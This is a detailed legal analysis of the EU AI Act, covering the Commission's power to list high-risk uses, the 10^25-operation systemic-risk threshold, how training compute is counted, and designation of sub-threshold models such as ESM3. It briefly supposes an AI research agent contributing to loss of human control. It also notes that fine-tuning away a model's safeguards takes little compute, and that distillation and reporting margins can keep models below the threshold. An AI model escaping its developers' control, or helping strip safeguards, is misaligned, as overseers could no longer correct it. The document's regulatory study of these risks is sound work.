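Whether the Commission could list a hacking tool as high-risk depends on the tool's intended user. If a company sells it to police to break into suspects' phones, it falls within area 6, and the Commission could list it if it posed enough risk. If the company supplies it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, Article 2(3) excludes it from the Act. If ordinary businesses buy it to test their own networks, it fits none of the eight areas.

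AI tools for testing power companies' networks are a borderline case. The Commission currently excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components, and gives the monitoring of grid networks as an example. But Article 7 does not require a new use to involve safety components, so the Commission could arguably list AI tools that probe or defend critical infrastructure.

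Extending the list this way would mostly regulate defenders. One could argue that a tool built to attack power stations is also intended for use "in" critical infrastructure, but criminals who build such tools will not assess their conformity or register them in an EU database. High-risk status sets conditions for selling a lawful product, so it is poorly suited to tools that should not be on sale at all.

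During the European Commission's 2026 review, one member state suggested considering a more natural remedy, a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission replied that existing EU laws seemed to cover the risks sufficiently, but it marked the idea for further monitoring. It could not have adopted the ban by delegated act, since only the legislature can change the list of prohibited practices in Article 5.

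### An agent that automates AI research

An agent that writes code, designs experiments and trains new models could contribute to a loss of human control if its developers stopped understanding what it was building. This agent fits the high-risk list worse than the other three do. Area 4 of the list covers systems that allocate tasks to workers or monitor them, so it would include the agent only if the agent managed human researchers. Even then, the main purpose would be to protect those researchers from unfair treatment.

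The developer may also never sell the agent. The high-risk rules apply when a provider places a system on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU, including for the provider's own use. A laboratory that runs the agent only on its own projects in California does neither. A laboratory that does so in Paris might be putting the agent into service, but it could then invoke the exclusion for scientific research. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before their release, which covers much of the work such an agent would do.

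The legislature did consider this danger, but in connection with models. Recital 110, on systemic risk, mentions models that train other models. The duties in Chapter V apply to such a model if it reaches the EU market, whatever use its provider intends.

### Why intended purpose is a poor guide to capability

A single general-purpose model could power all four systems. Rewording its sales brochure can change its status under Annex III, but not its ability to find a software vulnerability or explain a laboratory technique. The European Commission notes in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition use outside the intended purpose.

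The draft partly addresses this. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. A company that advertises its chatbot for "every business task" and shows it ranking job applicants could therefore be selling a high-risk system.

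Listing a use as high-risk works less well for catastrophic uses. A provider that really excludes recruitment loses customers in a lucrative market, but no provider loses respectable customers by excluding attacks on power stations. If the Commission managed to list a use with catastrophic potential, providers of general models could clearly prohibit it in all their materials and stay outside the high-risk category, while their models remained just as capable of it.

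In 2026 Parliament and Council wrote a rule that doesn't depend only on a system's intended purpose. Their ban on sexual deepfakes covers systems intended to produce them and also systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. A similar rule for help with biological weapons would depend on what a system can do and how well its provider has safeguarded it. The Commission cannot write such a rule under Article 7, because any system it adds to Annex III must be "intended to be used" in a listed area.

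Responsibility can also shift to whoever adapts a system. If an energy company takes a general-purpose system that is not high-risk and changes its purpose to running a grid, the energy company becomes the provider of the resulting high-risk system under Article 25. The original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A frontier developer can therefore avoid this duty by prohibiting such changes, even though it knows far more about the model's weaknesses than the energy company does.

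### Would the duties help?

Listing a use would trigger the Act's high-risk requirements, which include cybersecurity (Osborne Clarke, 2026), risk management, human oversight and the automatic logging of events.

These duties suit the grid agent well. Its provider would have to look for foreseeable ways it could fail, test it, and design it so that operators can understand, override and stop it. Logs would help investigators reconstruct a blackout. The cybersecurity requirement covers attempts to manipulate the system, such as by corrupting its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs, which a hostile state could plausibly do. Human oversight is the weakest of these protections, because an operator cannot check decisions made in milliseconds, and a stop button is of little use if the grid can no longer run without the agent.

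The Act's high-risk requirements are less useful against deliberate misuse. The risk-management duty in Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse once a system is high-risk, so the provider of a listed protein-design tool would have to consider whether a customer might design a toxin. But human oversight relies on the user, who in this case is the attacker. If customers run the tool on their own computers, the attacker also controls the logs. The provider would need to screen customers or refuse certain requests, and the requirements don't specifically mention either.

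For an agent that automates AI research, the high-risk duties would often come too late, because providers must meet them before sale or first use in the EU, and the danger may arise while the developer is still training or testing the agent. Providers of systemic-risk models already have more relevant duties under Chapter V, including testing the model adversarially and protecting it from theft. Adding such an agent to Annex III would mainly produce a second set of documents about how one product uses the model.

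### Can the Commission use the power yet?

The 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules leaves unclear whether the Commission can already amend Annex III or must wait until 2 December 2027. The postponement applies "as regards AI systems classified as high-risk", which could mean that it delays the rules for those systems but not the Commission's powers. The Commission's 2026 review gives this reading some support by describing the monitoring and revision of the Act as applying "even before" the high-risk rules do, but it does not say that a delegated act could take effect early. McCann FitzGerald's briefing for infrastructure operators explains when companies must comply but does not address when the Commission may act.

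The answer affects timing more than substance. If the Commission has to wait and adopts an act on 2 December 2027, the ordinary objection period would run until 2 March 2028, or until 2 June if Parliament or the Council extended it. If it may act earlier, it could have a new use on the list the day the duties begin. Waiting would also leave only 20 months before the power comes up for renewal in August 2029.

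The Commission has shown little urgency about changing the list. In 2025 it asked the public which systems to add to or remove from Annex III, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission launches public consultation on high-risk AI systems*. Many member states said in meetings that they saw no need for changes, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought it premature to amend a list whose rules did not yet apply. The May 2026 review produced no delegated act. According to the Portuguese government's summary, digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), the Commission wants experience with the classification guidelines before it judges how well the high-risk rules work. The systems it chose to monitor further include self-help and emotional-support chatbots.

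## Can the Commission change the threshold for systemic-risk models?

The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, and it has been discussing an update since at least July 2025. As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 operations. A new threshold would change which developers face the Act's strictest duties by default, but it would have to fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which only the legislature can change.

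### How the threshold works

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" such as benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do). The Commission is supposed to specify those tools by delegated act. Until it does, the compute threshold in Article 51(2) largely determines who has to comply.

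A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can learn this before training starts. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they should estimate the total before the main training run.

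The threshold only creates a presumption, which a provider can try to rebut. The provider may submit evidence with its notification, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument because, in its view, a model with good filters still poses systemic risk, and the filters are part of how the provider deals with that risk. If the Commission accepts the evidence, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

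A model below the threshold still legally counts as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities. But its provider normally has no duty to report it, so in practice the Commission would have to find and designate it.

### A class that moves with the frontier

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can fall outside the definition while remaining just as dangerous. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that the level of capability needed to meet the definition will change as models improve.

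This affects new releases too. Suppose a company releases a model in 2027 that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and performs about as well as the best models of 2025. The company has to notify the Commission, but it can rebut the presumption by showing that many newer models score higher on every test.

The Commission has some room to resist. The Act does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced", so officials could include the best thirty rather than the best three. Officials also compare models at the time of notification. The guidelines describe no procedure for a provider to have its model removed from the class because competitors have since overtaken it, unless the Commission designated the model individually. A model may therefore stay in the class for some time after it has fallen behind the frontier.

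### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

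6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations

This is just below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens of data, the total is 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. A model trained on that much data reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them would overstate the total.

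A developer can also calculate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 operations in just over 23 days.

The guidelines also settle what belongs in the total. As a general rule, developers should include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

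| Computation | Counts toward the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning by the same provider | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded data | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
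| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Testing and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

These rules can determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it. Suppose that 600 billion of the 100-billion-parameter model's training tokens came from a private model of the same size, whose developer kept only one token in ten. The private model would have generated 6 trillion tokens, using about two operations per parameter for each token. This adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer had used a public synthetic dataset instead, the total would have stayed at 9 × 10^24.

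The Commission accepts compute estimates within a margin of 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was as high as 1.17 × 10^25. Training after release also counts, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model. A model below the threshold at launch can therefore pass it later.

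### Modified models

Many companies adapt models that someone else trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, so the European Commission set a test in its guidelines. The change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations for the 400-billion-parameter model above. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company neither knows nor can estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Anyone who exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model takes on the full set of duties for the modified version.

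Very few modifications are that large, as the Commission acknowledges, and dangerous ones can use very little compute. Someone who fine-tuned the 400-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens to remove its safeguards would use about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the limit. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards had significantly changed the systemic risk, although its own number would count against that argument.

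There is also a gap just below the threshold. If a second company added 2 × 10^24 operations to the model trained with 9 × 10^24, the combined total would exceed 10^25. But neither company would have to notify the Commission, because the first company's model never passed the threshold and the second company's modification, at 22% of the original compute, would be too small to make it a provider under the indicative test.

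The one-third rule comes from the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can rewrite it without adopting a delegated act or giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. The courts could still reject the Commission's interpretation.

### How many models are above the line?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. The newest entries are from mid-2025, so the number must now be higher. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to infer it from benchmark scores, costs or the hardware a company owns. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and it names another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot rule out.

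Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Eight models have no numerical estimate.

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) gave a median projection of 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gave about 10 models and its aggressive one about 80. These projections can't be tested against a list that ends in mid-2025 with two such models. In April, the journalist Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25, the more relevant level for the Act, within months.

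The threshold has fallen far behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so the Act's threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4 and few other models at the time. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put today's leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the threshold, when he criticised a US proposal to use the same cutoff (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

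Any fixed replacement would also become outdated. In its median scenario, Epoch AI assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a new threshold would fall another factor of ten behind the largest run in about 18 months.

### The update that has not come

In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The French company Mistral might benefit. Epoch AI puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 operations and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25, so even a modest increase to 2.5 × 10^25 would take both below the threshold. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

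The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law, and the July 2026 amendment did not change Article 51.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria. However, the Commission can review the threshold without changing it, and in April Bertuzzi reported that it had still not promised a new one, although experts and governments had urged it to act.

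No draft delegated act appears to have been published since. The AI Board met again on 18 November 2026, and the meeting summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a review of technological developments but not the threshold. The Board's next meeting is due in early March 2027. Even if the Commission began consulting on a draft now, a new threshold would be unlikely to apply before summer 2027 unless Parliament and the Council both cleared it early.

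Raising the threshold has probably become harder to defend. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that systemic risk rose sharply in 2026, as new models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities. They want the EU to enforce the existing rules in full.

### What a higher threshold would do

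One argument for raising the threshold is that it would let the AI Office's evaluation unit focus on fewer models. The unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If they must follow dozens of models, including many that no longer come close to the frontier, they will have less time to examine the few that might do something new. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also argues that drawing the line too broadly subjects developers of relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. Sacks made a similar point about smaller companies, which can less easily afford to comply.

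If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, 23 of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate would fall below it. Officials could then study the remaining two in depth. Providers of the other 23 would no longer be presumed to have duties to test for biological misuse, report serious incidents or protect the model against theft. The Commission could still show that one of these models had high-impact capabilities, or designate it, but the same 36 people would have to find and prove this.

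Whether this is a good trade depends on how much training compute a model needs to become dangerous. If only models trained with 10^27 operations can give serious help with a weapon, a threshold of 10^26 loses very little. If a well-designed model can do it with 3 × 10^25, the Act would stop covering that model by default. An attacker needs only a model that is good enough and poorly guarded. Strict duties at the frontier might push attackers toward models just below it.

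The trade-off looks worst for models whose weights anyone can download. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to systemic-risk models, so if an open model dropped out of that class, its provider could be freed from both the safety duties and some of the documentation duties. If someone later discovered that the model had a dangerous ability, nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

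Raising the threshold on its own would make the Act more focused but less protective. Raising it would be more useful for reducing catastrophic risk if the Commission first had another reliable way to catch dangerous models below the new threshold.

### Is compute a good proxy?

Training compute has practical advantages over the alternatives. It combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. Developers can estimate that number before training begins, while tests can only be run once a model exists. Compute also correlates with benchmark performance closely enough for Epoch AI to estimate one from the other.

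The European Commission nevertheless calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and Epoch AI's data include models that perform like ones trained with much more compute. To check its method, the group estimated the compute of several models from their test scores and compared the results with the true figures. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but it performed like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-v2 was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 and performed like a model trained with 4.6 times as many. Part of the difference is error in the method, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But training techniques also keep improving, which lets developers get more capability from each operation.

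A compute threshold can also include models for reasons unrelated to their risk. Epoch AI's list has three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, because making video takes a lot of computation. They may be useful for disinformation but are unlikely to help anyone design a pathogen. Epoch AI also searched for biology models above 10^25 and found none, so the threshold misses the specialised models that biosecurity experts might worry about most.

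Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Their performance depends partly on how much computation they use to do this, which the threshold ignores. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all below the 10^25 threshold. The rules do count some of this computation when it is used in training. A developer typically trains a reasoning model on large numbers of its own attempted solutions, and generating them, including the failed ones, should count as producing private synthetic data.

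Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is a larger gap. Suppose a company uses a frontier model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10^27 operations, to write a trillion tokens of private training data for a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, and generating the data adds about 2 × 10^24. The total is less than half the threshold because the 10^27 operations used to train the large model do not count. The small model would not match the large one in general, but it might come close in the field the data covered.

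All these figures also come from the developers. The open letter that Uuk describes calls on the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about compute and evaluation results. Without such checks, a company just above the threshold has an incentive to choose the lowest estimate within the permitted margin.

### What Article 51(3) would allow

Any change under Article 51(3) must be necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify one. More efficient hardware can be a reason to raise the threshold, because cheaper computation lets more companies reach it, while better algorithms can be a reason to lower it, because developers then need fewer operations to match the frontier.

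The Commission could therefore lower the threshold with the right evidence. If several models trained with 5 × 10^24 operations matched the leading models on a broad range of tests, a threshold at that level would reflect the state of the art. The case for lowering it would be much weaker if those models were far behind the frontier but could still help develop a biological weapon. The threshold identifies models presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and these models would not meet the definition of that term in Article 3(64), so their danger alone would not bring them within the purpose of the power.

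Replacing the number with a capability test would also be legally risky. The power exists to keep "these thresholds" up to date, which implies that they continue to exist, and the presumption in Article 51(2) refers specifically to computation. It would be safer to keep a compute threshold and add capability tests beside it. The European Commission seems to expect that such tests could become a new trigger for notification. Its guidelines describe the compute threshold and the rule on modified models as the only triggers "in the absence of a delegated act" that changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks and indicators.

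The Commission could probably do most to redirect the Act under Article 51(3) through its choice of tests. Article 3(64) refers to capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, but it does not say that a model must match them at everything. The Commission could select tests of skill in virology or hacking and argue that a general-purpose model which equals the frontier in such a field has high-impact capabilities, even if it is weaker at other tasks. A provider would reply that the legislature meant overall capability, and that reading is also plausible. Under either reading, the standard would remain relative to the most advanced models. A score fixed in 2027 might match the frontier that year but only an ordinary model two years later, and the Commission would then have to raise it or defend a test that no longer measured the state of the art.

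Counting the computation used to run a model after its release would depart further from the Act's text. Article 51(2) counts computation used for a model's "training", which recital 111 describes as work done to improve the model "prior to deployment". Adding customers' later use would change what the law measures, which goes beyond adjusting a threshold. It would also be hard to apply, since one customer may run a model on a problem for two seconds and another for two days. But the Commission could account for use in a benchmark, for example by testing what a model can do with a large amount of computation for each problem. That would measure the relevant ability and fit the Commission's power to supplement benchmarks.

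The Commission might also try a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would follow the state of the art more closely than any fixed number. But developers often keep their compute secret, so a company could not tell whether it had exceeded the threshold unless the Commission published a figure each year. Opponents could then object that the Commission was changing the threshold annually without giving Parliament and the Council the chance to veto each change.

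Finally, the Commission could change how developers count training compute. If it decided that a distilled model's total should include the compute used to train its parent, the 30-billion-parameter model described above would go from less than half the threshold to about a hundred times the threshold, with no change to the number in Article 51(2). The Commission could do this by revising its guidelines or by adopting a delegated act on measurement methods under Article 53(5). The delegated act would bind developers but be open to veto. A developer would have a strong argument in court that the parent's training is not part of "its training", the wording of Article 51(2). Smaller changes, such as counting the training of auxiliary models, would be easier to defend and affect fewer companies.

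## Can a dangerous model below the threshold be brought in?

The Commission can classify a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model by individual decision, however little computation its developer used. This designation needs no delegated act or consent from Parliament or the Council. Designation would suit a small language model that turned out to be very good at hacking. It probably would not work for a model that only designs proteins, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models and has linked that term to the ability to generate language.

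### What the Commission has to show

The Commission can bring in a model below the threshold under Article 51(1)(b) if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to the high-impact capabilities described in the previous section. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under Recital 111, the decision should rest on an "overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII, so a model can score low on several of them and still qualify.

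The Commission's Q&A describes designation as a way to capture models "with an impact equivalent to the most advanced models". The word "impact" may give the Commission some extra scope to designate less advanced models, since a model well behind the frontier could do as much damage as a leading one. A provider would answer that impact here means market reach, and that in any case a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues also read the annex narrowly. They accept that its criteria are broader than compute but think the criteria remain tied to a definition that concerns only the most advanced models.

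The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the seven criteria.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Size |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Size |
| (c) Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | Size |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as biological sequences, and state-of-the-art thresholds for each type | Danger, in part, by pointing to sensitive fields |
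| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Danger, through capability |
| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Market reach |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Market reach |

Five of the seven criteria measure size or reach. None of the seven covers how severe or reversible the harm could be, although Article 7(2) lists both for high-risk uses. The annex also omits whether anyone can download the model. People who download a model and run it privately may never register with its provider, so a widely copied model could have few registered users. Passing 10,000 business users only creates a presumption that a model has a high impact on the market, which the Commission weighs with the other criteria.

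The 30-billion-parameter model from the previous section was trained on data from a frontier model and used less than half the compute threshold. Suppose it matches the best models at finding software vulnerabilities and can use hacking tools without supervision. Criteria (a) and (c) count against designation, and (f) and (g) may too if the model is new. The Commission would have to rely mainly on criterion (e), which an overall assessment allows. The provider could object that the model matches frontier models in only one field, but it could hardly deny that the model is general-purpose when it also writes essays and translates contracts.

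Finding the model is the harder part, because officials may learn what it can do only after its release. By then its weights may be public, and a designation would bind only the provider.

### Rewriting the criteria

*Article 52* (European Commission online edition) allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending Annex XIII "by specifying and updating the criteria set out in that Annex". The Commission could make a criterion more precise, for example by naming the cyber and virology tests that count under criterion (e), or keep one in line with technical change, for example by replacing the figure of 10,000 business users.

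Adding an eighth criterion, such as the severity of possible harm, would be riskier. The legislature wrote "adding or modifying" for the list of high-risk uses, so a court might conclude that it left out "adding" here on purpose. But the Commission could achieve some of the same results through the existing criteria. It could specify that downloads count towards reach under criterion (f), or add chemical structures to the examples in criterion (d).

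Criterion (d) also refers to thresholds "for each modality", meaning each type of input or output. The Commission could therefore treat 10^24 operations as a strong sign of high-impact capabilities in a model of biological sequences, while leaving the general threshold at 10^25. This would do more to redirect the Act than most changes to the general threshold, because it would direct attention to a dangerous field, not just to large models. But the lower threshold would only guide case-by-case decisions, and developers wouldn't have to notify anyone.

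The Commission's internal note of February 2026 gave the systemic-risk criteria low priority, though according to LexisNexis it was unclear whether that ruled out adopting them in 2026. No draft appears to have followed. The Commission can already designate models under the existing criteria, which limits the effect of the delay. The main drawback is that developers have little idea which test results would lead to a designation.

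### Who can issue an alert?

Only the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The Commission says most of them work in universities, and the panel includes specialists in model evaluation, cyber offence and measuring compute. Members cannot be employees of a model provider.

Any member may start preparing an alert without a request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the whole panel, or 31 of 60 members, to issue it. The Commission pays members only for work that the AI Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do it unpaid. They can gather evidence through hearings, which three members may request. A request for a provider's internal documents must serve one of the panel's tasks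 and have the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition, allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact point for the provider. The article on designation, however, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. This should make little practical difference, since the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after either kind of alert.

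The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. It must inform the AI Board before taking any of these steps. If it decides against all of them, it closes the alert. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask the panel for more information before then.

The Commission therefore has to answer an alert quickly but does not have to designate the model. The implementing regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. The legislature may have expected more, since it wrote in *Recital 163* that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

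### Has the Commission designated a model?

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. That list should include models above the compute threshold as well as designated ones, so without it outsiders cannot be sure which models the Commission considers systemic-risk.

There is no public sign of a qualified alert either. The scientific panel could not have issued one before June 2026, because it had no members. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) reports that on 23 November the panel discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel had also contributed questions to information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission mentions no alert,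 but an unpublished one is possible, because members must keep confidential information secret and the rules do not expressly require alerts to be public.

### How a provider can contest its classification

A provider whose model passes the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. If the Commission designates a model instead, Article 52 describes only what happens after the decision. But EU law gives companies a general right to be heard before an authority takes an individual decision against them, so the Commission would have to let the provider comment first. The provider could also ask the EU courts to annul the designation.

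Six months after a designation, the provider may ask the Commission to reassess it, giving objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. For example, a provider designated on 1 March 2027 could first ask on 1 September 2027. If the Commission reassessed the model and confirmed the designation on 1 December 2027, the provider could ask again on 1 June 2028.

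The most obvious new reason would be that other developers had released better models, so the designated model no longer matched the most advanced ones. The Commission would be in a stronger position if it had based the original designation on the model's impact as well as its capabilities.

### A protein-design model

ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. A user supplies part of this information and the model predicts the rest, which lets researchers design new proteins and compare many variants on a computer before making any. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

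Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compared ESM3's capabilities with a seven-step account of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing an agent. They judged that access to the model could make four of the steps easier: designing an agent, learning from tests, producing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They therefore want ESM3's provider to have the duties that come with systemic risk, which would probably lead it to restrict who can use the model.

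In two respects, ESM3 resembles what Annex XIII describes. It works with biological sequences, which the annex gives as an example of a relevant input or output, and published research presents it as a leading model for protein design. Its training compute does not prevent designation, since Article 51(1)(b) sets no compute minimum.

But Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. Under Article 3(63), such a model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into a variety of other systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition. It can also generate protein sequences, predict structures, infer a sequence from a structure, and annotate what proteins do. It is unclear whether these are a wide range of distinct tasks or variations on one, because the Act does not specify whether generality within a single field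 is enough.

The recitals give arguments both for and against treating a biological model such as ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, display significant generality, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. But the examples in recital 99 are models that generate text, audio, images or video. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but this is weaker support for including ESM3 than it seems, since the legislature may have had in mind a broad language model that can also read protein sequences.

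The European Commission took a narrower view in its July 2025 guidelines. Under its indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's reason is that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It lists models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the definition. As Qureshi and colleagues point out, ESM3 does not produce human language, so it fails this test.

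The version that anyone can download probably fails the compute part of the test too. Qureshi and colleagues give a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. The usual formula gives a much lower total:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) = 6.5 × 10^21 operations

The small ESM3 would have needed about 165 passes through the data to reach the higher figure. The 98-billion-parameter version would have needed between two and three, so the figure probably belongs to that one. If so, the largest ESM3 is well above 10^23, but the small one, which has no filter for an attacker to get past, is well below it.

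### What new guidelines could fix

The Commission could remove some of the obstacles to designating ESM3 by rewriting the guidelines, but the rest come from the Act's definitions and exclusions, which it cannot change.

| Obstacle | Source | Can the Commission remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not generate language | Guidelines | Yes |
| The small version probably used less than 10^23 operations | Guidelines | Yes |
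| Models of physical systems are an example of what falls outside | Guidelines | Yes |
| The model must have significant generality and perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Article 3(63) | No, though it can adopt a broader reading |
| Systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities | Article 3(65) | No |
| Models solely for scientific research and development are outside the Act | Article 2(6) | No |

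Qureshi and colleagues suggest dropping the language criterion, making an exception to it, or adding a test for models that perform many distinct tasks within one field. The Commission could build on research by its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), which worked with a pool of experts between September 2024 and June 2025 on methods for deciding which models are general-purpose and when they pose systemic risk.

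If the Commission dropped only the language criterion, the largest ESM3 model would pass the indicative test, but the downloadable version probably would not. Lowering the compute figure for every model would bring in many small models of little concern, whose providers would have to meet at least some of the Act's ordinary documentation duties. A separate criterion for biological models would be more precise.

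Qureshi and colleagues think the easiest short-term remedy is to designate ESM3 directly, preferably revising the guidelines soon afterwards. It would be safer to revise the guidelines first, because EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or justify a departure. EvolutionaryScale could quote the language criterion against the Commission, even though the Commission says in the guidelines that it will always need to assess individual cases and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

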